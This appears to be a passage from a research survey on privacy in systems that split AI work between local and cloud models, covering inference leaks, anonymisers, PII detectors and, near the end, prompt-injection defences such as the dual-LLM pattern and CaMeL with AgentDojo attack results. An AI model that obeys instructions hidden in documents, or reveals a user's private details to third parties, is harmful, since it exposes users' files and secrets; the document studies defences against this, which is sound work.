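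For example, an assistant booking a room for a user with diabetes might ask for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The hotel could guess that the user has diabetes even though the request never mentions it. Asking only whether the room has a refrigerator would meet the same need and reveal much less.

The next table gives results after the researchers told each assistant not to overshare. They sampled five replies for each case and counted a leak if any revealed the fact. For the guesses, they subtracted the rate at which the reader named the fact when the assistant's memory did not contain it.

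| Assistant | Stated the fact | Reader's first guess right | Right within three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 21.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 14.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 23.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 33.4% | 37.4% |

A test that searched only for the secret itself would have given GPT-6.1 Sol a perfect score. PAPILLON's leakage score would also miss clues that reveal the secret indirectly. Giving GPT-6.1 Sol more time to reason did not help. With the privacy instruction, the share of correct first guesses stayed between 21% and 25% at every reasoning setting.

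The assistants in this test have the local model's job, since they know the secret and decide what to send. They are much stronger than any model that runs on a laptop, yet they still revealed the secret in at least an eighth of cases. The recipients were hotels, airlines and colleagues instead of a cloud provider, and people tell a hotel about their needs in a way they might not tell a chatbot. But the result did not depend on a long history, web access or a second database, so it applies to task splitting better than the other results do.

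| Test | What the attacker had | What a provider in a split system would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix ratings | 1,000 full records and some known ratings | A second source of data about the user, unless it bought one |
| Donated histories | Nearly everything the user had typed | The user's own words |
| Hacker News users | A summary of all their posts, and the web | Most of the text |
| *AGENTDOXX* without search | One interview of about 800 words | Little, if the request is long and the user well known |
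| *InferPriv* | One outgoing message | Nothing |

The tests differ in web access, but the amount of text matters more. The model that answers a request may be unable to search the web, but its provider can run a searching agent over the stored messages at any time, and the stored text grows with every request from the same account. The provider also has the name or payment details for most accounts, so it does not need to identify those users. The danger for them is that the provider can add inferred traits to a name it already has.

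### Anonymisers that test their own output

Defenders reply that many of these attacks succeed against poor sanitisation. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, showed how misleading it can be to count only the items a tool removes. One tool masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers, such as names, in European court judgments, but protected only 33% of the personal facts from a model that read the masked text.

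A better method is to have a model attack the text before anyone sends it. The attacker infers what it can and identifies the words that allowed each inference. An anonymiser then changes those words, and the process repeats until the attacker fails. Krčo and colleagues tested this on texts that stated personal details plainly. Given an exact list of the traits to hide, the method reduced re-identification from 100% to 2%. It left 44% of people identifiable when given only five of the 15 traits, and 56% when given Presidio's general-purpose list. The method therefore depends on someone listing the right traits, but a user, like the teacher with the cello, can't know beforehand which detail will be revealing.

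*AURA*, by Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tries to find those details for each text:

1. A model with web search reads the text and adds to a standard list of eight traits anything else that might identify the speaker.
2. Another model infers these traits and rewrites the text, over several rounds, until it can infer no more or reaches a limit. The passages it changed are the risky ones.
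3. AURA returns to the original text and writes several replacements for those passages only. An attacker tests each version, and AURA picks the least revealing, using the loss of information to settle ties.

The researchers tested the method on 53 real interviews whose speakers an agent had already identified. Three attacking models with web search then read the cleaned versions. To measure what survived, the researchers counted the pairs of facts a reader could still recover, each linking something about the speaker's background to something the speaker had said.

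| Method | People re-identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| Earlier self-testing anonymiser | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA with eight standard traits | 3–12 | 72.9–74.7% |
| AURA with traits found for each text | 0–7 | 76.0–76.1% |
| Strictest random word replacement | 0 | 0% |

The AURA rows use Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, which could run on a powerful computer at home or in an office. AURA protects privacy much better than Presidio, but it loses about a fifth of the information. That loss is probably acceptable to a researcher studying what people think about AI, but it may not be to a doctor asking about a patient, because the rare symptom that identifies the patient may also determine the diagnosis. AURA resisted the three attackers in the tests, but that doesn't guarantee privacy, because a later attacker may do better.

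The first step is also hard to do privately. To find the extra traits, AURA gave the original text to a model with web search, which was DeepSeek-V4 Flash in these two cases. Someone trying to keep the text from a cloud provider can't do that, and even a local model would send revealing searches to a search engine. The version with eight standard traits avoids this problem but left more people identifiable.

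These anonymisers also tend to protect one person per text. In the court judgments, Oh and colleagues told a self-testing anonymiser to protect the applicant. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, it protected 47% of the facts about applicants but only 36% of the facts about everyone named. If a user asks for advice about a quarrel with a colleague, the anonymiser might disguise the user well but leave the colleague recognisable.

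A split system could use the same idea by having the local model try to infer private details from each request before sending it, which GTKA does not do. The check would have to cover everything the provider has already received, since the four requests in the teacher's example each look safe alone. *AURA* and the earlier anonymiser work on one text at a time, while *CAMP* (2026), a masking system for conversations with many turns, is designed around the combined risk. Even with a check on the combined requests, the attacking model on the user's device would be weaker than the provider's best model, as GTKA's was.

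## Perplexity's Hybrid Compute: a small model decides what leaves the device

On 1 September 2026, the AI search company Perplexity released Hybrid Compute, a commercial version of task splitting for Macs. It works inside Computer, an AI agent that carries out long tasks for subscribers. A cloud model plans the work, a local model handles private files, and a much smaller model called the *Privacy Gate* checks text before it leaves the Mac. The gate looks for particular kinds of detail, such as names and account numbers. Unlike AURA's attacker, it does not try to work out what a reader could infer from the text.

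### A lawyer's brief, divided between the Mac and the cloud

In one of Perplexity's demonstrations, a lawyer had to update a draft brief using privileged case files. Nuñez (2026), in *Your files stay put*, describes how the system divides such a task:

1. A cloud model breaks the request into smaller tasks and decides where each one should run.
2. Cloud agents search public case law. Perplexity says that only anonymised legal questions leave the Mac for this.
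3. A local model reads the case files and does the work that depends on them.
4. The gate scans outgoing text. When it flags something, the lawyer chooses whether to keep that part of the task on the Mac or share it.

The gate checks prompts, memory, logs and tool output, according to MacTech's *Perplexity introduces hybrid computing on the Mac* (2026). Hall, citing the company's website, reports in *Perplexity launches privacy-minded ‘hybrid compute’ AI feature for Mac* that the gate can also replace a name with a placeholder, send the rest, and restore the name when the answer returns. The table shows who sees what, based on Perplexity's description.

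| | Cloud models | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Yes, because a cloud model plans the task | Only the steps it receives |
| The private files | Only what the gate misses or the user agrees to share | Yes |
| The results of local steps | No, according to Perplexity | Yes |

The last row is the least certain. Jon Staff, who leads Perplexity's Mac and iPhone engineering, said of the local steps that "none of those tokens go to the cloud". But the cloud model directs the task, so it must at least receive a signal that a step has finished. It often also needs some information about the result to plan the next step, as with the doctor's question about lithium.

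The goal is much more exposed than the files, as in MinionS. In another demonstration, an agent revised a private equity firm's financial model using confidential projections and compared the deal with similar public companies. Even if the search named nobody, the companies chosen for comparison would suggest the target's industry and size. In a third, the founder of a pottery shop started a marketing analysis from an iPhone, and Computer then asked for permission to reach the Mac in the studio. The gate runs on the Mac, so the founder's request apparently reached the cloud without passing through the gate.

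Nobody appears to have tested Perplexity's claims independently. Gear Live's *Perplexity’s New Mac Feature* (2026) points out that almost everything known about what stays local comes from the company. Enterprise customers can inspect a record of what left each device, but other users mostly have to rely on what Perplexity tells them.

### The detector behind the gate

Perplexity has published the detector, *pplx-pii-masking*, so outsiders can at least examine that part. It has about 600 million parameters and reads up to 4,096 tokens at a time, so software has to split longer documents. It sorts personal details into nine categories, including names, addresses, account numbers and passwords, and scores the whole conversation for sensitivity.

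Gear Live reports that the gate can detect 37 kinds of personal information, but that number probably comes from the detector's output labels. The detector has nine categories, each with four labels: one each for the beginning, middle and end of an item, and one for single-token items. Another label marks ordinary text, which brings the total to 9 × 4 + 1 = 37.

None of the nine categories covers a planned takeover or a new idea for a proof like Buckmaster and Alpöge's. The sensitivity score might catch some confidential work, but the model's documentation does not define what makes a conversation sensitive.

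The published test results vary widely by benchmark. On Perplexity's own benchmark of 13,479 documents, *pplx-pii-masking-MLX*, the version recommended for Macs, caught about three quarters of the characters in private items (74.8% recall). Its precision was 41.0%, so most of the characters it flagged were not marked as private. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 53.0 out of 100 on this benchmark and 95.0 on AI4Privacy, a widely used collection of artificial texts.

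Document length may explain part of the difference. According to Gear Live, Perplexity reports that recall falls from about 97% on short passages to roughly 69% on documents longer than 10,000 characters (about 1,700 words). Most contracts and case files are longer than that.

### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

OpenAI released a similar detector, Privacy Filter, in April 2026. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million of them for any one token, so it can run on a laptop. It labels every token in a single pass and then chooses the most plausible sequence of labels, which helps it mark a whole address as one item. Users can adjust it to hide more or less text.

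In its model card, OpenAI (2026) reports 94.0% precision and 98.0% recall on PII-Masking-300k, another set of artificial texts. Both figures rose slightly after the company corrected errors in the benchmark's labels. On SPY, a set of invented medical consultations and legal questions, precision was 41.4% and recall 79.5%. SPY counts only the writer's own details as private, which lowers the precision of any detector that also hides other people's details. Further training on a tenth of SPY's training examples raised the F1 score from 54.5 to 96.2. To get the same improvement, a law firm would first have to label examples from its own files.

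The detector relies heavily on nearby clues. OpenAI tested it on simple sentences where a clue, such as "my home landline number", came before the private item, on sentences where the clue came after it, and on items with no clue. The table gives the detector's recall in each case.

| Position of the clue | Phone numbers | Addresses | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the item | 91.9% | 41.4% | 86.3% |
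| After the item | 57.4% | 36.8% | 70.5% |
| No clue | 31.8% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

This problem gets worse when the clue is far from the text it explains. In one kind of test, a writer says early on that "marigold" will mean an electricity account number, then gives the number much later under that name. Recall fell as the gap grew. OpenAI suggests that the training data had too few examples like this, but the model's design also sets a limit. Each of its eight layers connects a token to at most 128 tokens on either side, so a clue can affect a label no more than 8 × 128 = 1,024 tokens away. The model accepts texts of 128,000 tokens, but an explanation on page one cannot affect how it labels a number on page ten.

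OpenAI states that Privacy Filter is not an anonymisation tool or a guarantee of compliance. It can miss unusual names, initials and new kinds of password, and it may do worse in languages other than English. OpenAI recommends keeping human review for medical, legal and financial work. In an example from the launch announcement, the filter correctly masks the names, contact details, account number and date in an email, but the remaining text still reveals an upcoming product launch.

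Tests by others have been less favourable. Security Boulevard's *Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter* (2026) describes a test by Tonic.ai, which sells a competing detector. With its default settings, Privacy Filter found 10% of the private items in text from the web and 38% in health records. Those defaults are deliberately cautious about what they hide, because hiding too much makes a text useless. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an outside evaluation on 32 data sets, also found that the detector's scores varied widely. It scored 0.855 out of 1 on AI4Privacy but 0.559 on Nemotron, a set of artificial texts from the chip company Nvidia. GPT-4o did better on medical, legal and financial text, but it runs in the cloud.

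### Rampart, a filter for the browser

The National Design Studio, a US government design office, released a much smaller filter in June 2026. *Introducing Rampart* (Groot and Coristine, 2026) describes a 14.7-megabyte program that runs in a web browser and typically takes about four milliseconds. Written rules find items that have a fixed structure, such as Social Security and card numbers, and a small language model, MiniLM, finds names and street addresses, which don't. The browser keeps the originals and puts them back into the chatbot's reply.

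Rampart had a recall of 98.4% on 30,000 texts in seven languages, compared with 97.4% for Privacy Filter and 65% for Presidio. The comparison favours Rampart because the test texts came from the same collection as much of its training data. The announcement also doesn't report precision, which is needed to interpret recall because a program that deleted every word would have a recall of 100%.

| | Perplexity's detector | Privacy Filter | Rampart |
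|---|---|---|---|
| Download size | 779 MB | About 2.8 GB | 14.7 MB |
| Method | A model labels each token | A model labels each token | Written rules and a small model |
| Test | Perplexity's own benchmark | PII-Masking-300k | Part of OpenPII |
| Precision | 41.0% | 94.0% | Not given |
| Recall | 74.8% | 98.0% | 98.4% |

Each maker used a different test, so the columns are not a ranking. Perplexity chose a benchmark on which its model did badly, but that may only mean Perplexity was more realistic or more candid than the other makers.

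Groot and Coristine call Rampart an early product and a first line of defence. In one of their examples, Maria Garcia asks for help finding affordable housing, and Rampart removes her name and Social Security number but leaves her monthly income of $1,950. In another, it removes a name and street but keeps the town and ZIP code. Leaving such details in is sensible because the chatbot needs them to judge whether somebody qualifies for help, but similar details narrowed down who the teacher with the cello could be.

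### What counts as a private item

A detector's score also depends on who labelled the test. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, wrote detailed definitions of 12 kinds of personal detail and had a model relabel two benchmarks to match. In one of them, AI4Privacy, for five kinds of detail, including passport and card numbers, 59–86% of the texts flagged by the original labels, the new labels or both were flagged only by the original ones. One was "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which AI4Privacy labels as containing a passport number although the sentence doesn't mention a passport.

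Hsu and Berlin found the opposite problem in Nemotron, whose labels often missed internet addresses inside web links, so a detector that caught them would have scored worse. Their own labels are not final either. Two other models judged samples of the disputed AI4Privacy cases and agreed with Hsu and Berlin about 70% of the time.

Hsu and Berlin then trained a detector with 141 million parameters on 1.12 million relabelled texts. They set it and three larger detectors, including Privacy Filter, to raise few false alarms on ordinary chats. The small detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under the new labels and in nine under the benchmarks' original labels. A small gate can therefore find structured details well, and its training data may matter more than its size.

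### Fifty items in one document

A detector with 97% recall can still miss at least one sensitive item in most long documents. If a detector catches each item with probability *r*, and its misses are independent, it catches all *n* items with probability *r*ⁿ. For 50 items at 97% recall, that is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%, so the document has about a 78% chance of leaving the device with at least one sensitive item still in it.

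| Recall | All 10 items caught | All 50 items caught | Average number missed out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 2% | Almost never | 15.5 |
| 97% | 74% | 22% | 1.5 |
| 98.4% | 85% | 45% | 0.8 |
| 99.8% | 98% | 90% | 0.1 |

For a 90% chance of a clean document, a detector would need a recall of 99.8%, which none of the three reached even on its best published test. Long documents tend to contain the most items, and Perplexity's detector has its lowest recall on them.

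Independence means that missing one item doesn't make the detector more likely to miss another. In practice, mistakes probably cluster, because a detector that fails on one unusual name or badly scanned page is likely to fail on the next. Suppose a firm checks 100 documents with 50 items each. At 97% recall, the detector misses 150 of the 5,000 items. If the mistakes are independent, they are spread over about 78 documents. If they all fall in three documents, every item in those three is exposed and the other 97 documents are clean. The 22% is therefore only an illustration and shouldn't be used as a forecast, and the risk for someone with an unusual name may be much higher than average.

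If a contract mentions a client 20 times and the detector treats each mention separately, it has a 54% chance of catching all 20. One missed mention is enough to reveal who the stand-in represents everywhere else. Ordinary software can prevent many of these misses by replacing every copy of a name once the detector has found it, much as PAAC does with its list.

An average also gives every item equal weight, although a missed passport number usually matters more than a missed street name. For this reason, *REDACT* (2026), a benchmark covering 51 kinds of personal detail in 25 languages, includes a separate group of highly sensitive items.

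### Facts that a text implies

Masking names does not remove facts that a reader can infer. In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) tested whether models could remove those too. They collected 514 texts, mostly emails from the energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state. For each text, they listed the separate facts a reader could learn from it, including those it only implies. For example, if a writer mentions attending a meeting at a company, the list might include the writer's connection to that company.

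Each text came with written rules about what was confidential. In one email, Phillip Allen asks for help financing a 134-unit apartment complex in San Marcos without personal guarantees from the investors. Removing Allen's name would not satisfy a rule that protects investment plans.

The models either deleted words that broke the rules (masking) or rewrote the text to remove whatever the rules protected. Some then revised their output. GPT-4.1-mini judged which facts a reader could still infer. In the table, "removed" is the share of sensitive facts readers could no longer infer, and "kept" is the share of other facts that survived.

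| Model | Removed: masking | Removed: one rewrite | Removed: two rewrites | Kept: masking | Kept: one rewrite | Kept: two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 41.8% | 63.4% | 80.9% | 75.8% | 57.2% | 37.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6% | 59.5% | 68.5% | 78.3% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.6% | 63.5% | 75.8% | 72.8% | 59.1% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.1% | 46.5% | 57.4% | 79.3% | 75.2% | 64.2% |

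GPT-5-mini scored 80.9% for secrecy, the best of the 11 models. Its rewritten texts still contained a fifth of the sensitive facts, though, and had lost nearly two thirds of the harmless ones.

Rewriting twice removed more sensitive facts than masking did, mainly because it removed more of everything. The extra rewriting did little to improve how well the models distinguished sensitive facts from others. One measure of this is the percentage of sensitive facts removed plus the percentage of other facts kept. A program that deleted facts at random would score 100, because it would remove both kinds at the same rate. Every combination of model and method scored between 116 and 128.

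After two rewrites, the small model Qwen3-4B, which can run on a laptop, removed almost as many sensitive facts as GPT-5 did (77.1%) and kept about the same share of the other facts. All of these models are now old, and the scores combine stated and implied facts, so they don't show how well current models handle implications alone. The scores do suggest that a gate that only masks would leave most confidential business information readable.

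### Written skills for small local models

If a small model makes poor decisions about what to send, better instructions might help. Ryu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *P2Skill*, gave local models with two or three billion parameters four written *skills*, which are reusable instructions for one job each:

1. Split the request into smaller tasks and flag any that contain personal details.
2. Decide whether the local or the cloud model should do each task.
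3. Reword any flagged task before it goes to the cloud.
4. Combine the answers and put the user's details back.

Ordinary software also searches each reworded task for patterns such as phone numbers and email addresses. If it finds one, it blocks the task, and the local model answers that task itself. A name that both the first skill and the software miss goes to the cloud, so Ryu and colleagues designed the first skill to flag too much rather than too little.

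A stronger model, Claude Sonnet, improved the skills. It answered practice requests, scored the local system's answers against its own, and named the symptom of each failure. A fixed rule traced each failure to one skill using the symptom and the local system's records. Claude was given only summary statistics when it rewrote the skill with the most failures, and software rejected new wordings that copied from the practice requests. Claude still received those requests in full when it answered them, so a company would have to practise on harmless ones, as with GTKA.

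The next table gives results on 600 requests from PUPA, PAPILLON's test set. Leakage and quality are measured much as in the PAPILLON study, with GPT-4o's answer to the full request as the standard for quality.

| Local model | Alone: quality | PAPILLON: leakage | PAPILLON: quality | P2Skill: leakage | P2Skill: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 87.7% | 78.8% | 87.0% | 15.6% | 69.0% |
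| Qwen3.5-2B | 84.3% | 59.1% | 68.5% | 27.3% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 28.3% | 60.2% |

With Gemma, P2Skill leaked about a fifth as much as PAPILLON, but its answers were worse. With Llama, it leaked slightly more but gave far better answers. Of the 600 test requests, 100 repeated text from requests used to tune or select the skills, so the test data was not entirely new to the system.

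Leakage still varied widely among the three models, even though Ryu and colleagues had tuned the skills for each one. On a second set of 160 requests, it was 0% with Gemma, 10.0% with Qwen and 66.3% with Llama. A company that replaced its local model would therefore have to test the whole system again.

All three local models also did better alone than with P2Skill, and alone they sent nothing off the device. For everyday requests like those in PUPA, using only the local model was often both the safest and the best choice.

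### Whether the local side becomes the weak point

Hybrid Compute uses a detector with 600 million parameters to guard against inferences by the strongest models available. The detector will miss some items, and the user sees only what it flags, so a report with no flags could mean that the message was safe or that the detector failed.

Hybrid Compute also gives confidential work to the weaker, local model, though staff told reporters that this is often the work that matters most to get right. In the lawyer's task, a cloud agent can find a relevant judgment, but the local model has to apply it to the privileged facts, and no cloud model can check the result.

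Ryu and colleagues found that outside help can make a small model's answers worse. Llama-3.2-3B kept quality for 65.7% of requests when working alone but only 24.2% as part of PAPILLON. Some of that loss may come from vague requests to the cloud, and some from poor merging of the answers. Perplexity's model choices at launch included Google's Gemma E4B and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as Llama has. The larger models should merge answers better, but they need a Mac with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, and no published test measures how well they do this job.

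The gate's protection also depends on how users answer its warnings. MacStories notes that users can let a cloud model have the flagged data. A user who approves every warning therefore gets no protection. If the gate catches 97% of sensitive items but the user wrongly approves a fifth of the genuine warnings, only 0.97 × 0.80, or about 78%, of the items are stopped. Out of 50 items, about 11 would get out, compared with 1.5 if the user made no wrong approvals.

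False alarms make careless approval more likely, and the detector's 41% precision suggests there could be many. Fixed company rules prevent some careless approvals by taking the decision away from a tired employee. Long tasks may require such rules anyway. The private equity demonstration ran for about 40 minutes without human input, so nobody was there to consider a warning.

Finally, the Mac becomes a more valuable target. It still holds the files, but now it also holds the list that matches stand-ins to real names and runs an agent with permission to read and act on private material. An attacker who took over the machine could read all of this directly, without having to infer anything. Staff pointed out that macOS confines the agent and makes it ask before doing anything outside its permissions. This limits the damage from a misbehaving local model, including one misled by a hostile document,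 but would not stop someone with full control of the computer.

Despite these worries, a mistake on the device usually exposes one item, while giving the whole file to a cloud model exposes every item in it. At 97% recall, the gate would let through an average of 1.5 items out of 50. Even at 69%, it would hold back more than 34. Hybrid Compute also has two layers of protection, because the local model reads the files and the gate only has to check outgoing messages. This is a clear improvement for someone who already pastes contracts into a chatbot, although a single missed item, such as the name of a takeover target, can matter more than the other 49 combined.

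The comparison is different for someone who would never have uploaded the file. Nuñez observes that Perplexity built its demonstrations around work that most professionals would keep away from a cloud-only agent. The lawyer's alternative might be a model that runs entirely on the Mac, or no AI at all. Compared with either, exposing an average of 1.5 items is a new risk, which the lawyer would have to weigh against the cloud model's help with planning and research.

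## The dual-model pattern and CaMeL: keeping the goal away from the model that reads the documents

An agent that correctly judges which files are private can still give them away if a document it reads contains instructions to do so. This attack, called prompt injection, can work because a language model receives the user's request and the document as one stream of text and can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the document's contents. The harm depends on what the model can access. A model with no tools can at worst write a misleading summary, but one that can read the user's files and send email can send those files to a stranger.

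Some websites already contain instructions aimed at AI models. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) confirmed 15,387 of them on 11,722 pages. About 70% were in parts of the page that browsers don't display. The most common told a model to return random numbers, and others promoted the site or tried to stop AI systems from using its text. Most were not attempts at theft. In the web archive that supplied most of the data, only about eight pages in a million contained such an instruction, though the keyword search used to find them misses unusual wordings. We can infer little from these figures about email, where an attacker can choose the victim.

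### One model plans and the other reads

The programmer Simon Willison, who named prompt injection, proposed a defence against it in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). It uses two models, which he calls privileged and quarantined. The privileged model, or *planner*, receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model, or *reader*, sees the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, the *controller*, passes material between them.

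If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the planner directs the controller to fetch the email and store it under a name such as $VAR1. It then directs the controller to get a summary of $VAR1 from the reader, store it as $VAR2, and show $VAR2 to the user. Because the planner handles only the names, a hostile line in the email can corrupt the summary but cannot make the planner send anything.

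Willison's one exception is that the planner may receive an answer from a short fixed list, such as "urgent" or "not urgent", because software can check that the answer is on the list. Low-bandwidth oversight and PlanTwin's form, which has no free-text field, also rely on a fixed set of messages.

The reader model gets only a narrow question and a piece of text, so it doesn't need to be told what the user is trying to do. This is a side effect of the pattern, which is meant to keep hostile text away from the planner and doesn't check how much a question reveals about the goal.

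Willison called the solution "pretty bad", because it makes an assistant harder to build and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner defeats it. Designers may also relax the rule on purpose. ConductorOne's *how we built guardrails into our ai agents* describes agents that decide whether employees should have access to company systems. One model summarises each request to remove phrases such as "please approve", and the deciding agent reads the summary. Summarising probably removes much of the pressure to approve, but it breaks Willison's rule, because a summary can still contain the instruction it was supposed to remove.

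### CaMeL: code, labels and rules

The dual-model pattern prevents hostile text from adding a step to the plan, but not from changing the information a step uses. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues pointed this out in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, and designed CaMeL to fix it. In their main example, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

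CaMeL's planner turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. It writes every step before any software opens the notes:

| Step in the program | Who carries it out | What the label on the result records |
|---|---|---|
| Find the notes of the last meeting | Ordinary software | It came from the notes |
| Extract Bob's address | The reader | It came from the notes, through the reader |
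| Extract the document's name | The reader | It came from the notes, through the reader |
| Fetch the document with that name | Ordinary software | It came from the user's drive, under a name taken from the notes, and only certain people may read it |
| Send the document to the address | Ordinary software, if the rules allow it | |

An *interpreter*, the software that runs the program, attaches the labels. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that each label records where a value came from and who may read it. Anything computed from a labelled value inherits the label, so passing the notes through the reader model does not make them trustworthy.

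Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against written rules. Here, the rule might allow the email only if the recipient is a trusted contact who may read the document. Suppose someone has tampered with the notes and the reader returns a stranger's address. The program still tries to send one document to one address, but the stranger fails the check, so CaMeL blocks the email or asks the user to approve it. The original dual-model pattern would have sent the document to the stranger.

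The interpreter is not a language model, so no text can persuade it to ignore a rule, but someone has to write and update the rules. Strict rules also lead to more approval requests, and Willison worries that tired users will approve everything. Hybrid Compute's warnings have the same weakness.

Because CaMeL checks each rule only when the program reaches the action it governs, a long task can fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security system that investigates an alert and then tries to disconnect a computer without the required approval. Their extension checks the whole program before it runs and sends it back to the planner to fix any violations.

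### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, chat and travel, into which researchers insert hostile instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to systems in which one agent directs several others. The researchers gave every agent its own planner and reader but set no rules about data, so the results show the effect of the separation alone. Each attack figure is based on 949 runs.

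| Model | Ordinary tasks solved without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

On average, CaMeL reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 12.9% to 0.2%. The newest models resisted nearly all of these attacks without CaMeL. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 in these tests, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating that as immunity, since participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every leading model tested. CaMeL's advantage is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

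This protection makes agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Stronger models are apparently better at writing a complete program in advance.

Another drawback is that CaMeL completes fewer tasks when its rules are on. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, its success rate was 66.7% with the rules off and 37.5% with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, the rate fell from 70.8% to 37.5%. The exact percentages are uncertain with so few tasks, but many of the failures have an obvious cause. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill, the amount and account number come from an untrusted file, and a strict rule will block the payment even when the bill is genuine.

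With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished. With them off, one of 240 attacks succeeded with GPT-5.2 and four of 382 with MiMo. Many attacks fail because they need an action that the program would never include, such as a payment when the user asked only for a summary of recent transactions. Garby and colleagues found this in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, and separation is normally enough to stop these. In the other 47, the program already contains an action that the attacker could misuse, so the labels and rules matter more.

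*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports an even larger drop in tasks solved on the whole of AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but it solved only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than defences that only filter text or add warnings, partly because CaMeL has to write long programs.

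### False answers and plans that cannot change

CaMeL limits where a value can go but cannot check whether the value is true. If the meeting notes name the wrong document and Bob is allowed to read it, the email passes every check. In the earlier example of the doctor, a misleading line in the records might cause the reader to report that a patient's kidney function is normal. The doctor would then get a dangerous answer even though nothing had left the computer.

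The problem is worst when the user wants the agent to do whatever a document says. One AgentDojo task is to read a file and make the payment it describes. If an attacker has replaced the file, the agent has no trusted information to compare it with. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, whose planner can decide in advance to accept certain untrusted values. Randori solved 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both in this payment task. One of the two successful attacks in the original CaMeL paper was the same case, which the paper considered outside the system's purpose.

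A planner can also accidentally give a document too much control. In another banking task, the user asks the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. In two runs without rules, CaMeL's planner wrote a program that could call any tool the file mentioned. The planner never saw the file, but the file's contents could still determine the agent's actions, which the separation is supposed to prevent.

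The opposite problem arises when the right next step depends on what the text says. For example, an online shop may ask the agent to log in before paying and then email it a code. The request is legitimate, but it comes from an untrusted page and the planner may not have expected it. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 shopping, programming and everyday tasks of this sort. Without a defence, GPT-4o solved 53% and Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60%. With CaMeL, no attacks succeeded, but none of the four models in the main comparison solved any of the tasks, so the protection was not useful.

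Every task in AgentDyn requires the agent to change its plan, but only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks do. Real work probably falls between the two, so AgentDojo overstates how practical CaMeL is and AgentDyn understates it.

One solution is to write a program that covers every likely event. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tries this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The average program had about 41 tool calls and 40 branching points, compared with about five calls and four branching points on AgentDojo. Hostile text can still influence which path the program takes, but it can't add a new one.

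Long programs may also keep running after a step goes wrong. In the maintenance tasks, an agent sometimes could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The planner had written the program before seeing this reply, so the program used the wrong data without detecting the error.

### What the provider of each model receives

If one company runs both the planner and the reader, CaMeL hides nothing from that company. The planner's messages contain the goal and the reader's contain the documents, so anyone with access to the company's logs can read both. *ToolFence* and Peters-Gill et al. used the same model in both roles, which is reasonable for a security test but offers no privacy from the provider.

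Privacy depends on where each model runs:

| Planner | Reader | What a provider receives |
|---|---|---|
| In the cloud | With the same provider | The goal and the documents |
| In the cloud | On the user's device | The goal, the program and any error reports |
| On the user's device | In the cloud | The documents and narrow questions about them |
| With one provider | With another | The goal at one company, the documents at the other |
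| On the user's device | On the user's device | Nothing |

The CaMeL paper suggests the arrangement in the second row because a small local model may be good enough to extract an address from a page, which is easier than writing a program. The planner's provider then never sees the documents or the reader's answers. For the doctor's question about lithium, the provider would still learn the patient's name and medicine from the request, as with MinionS, but it would not receive the test results or the sentence about the overdose, which would stay on the doctor's computer.

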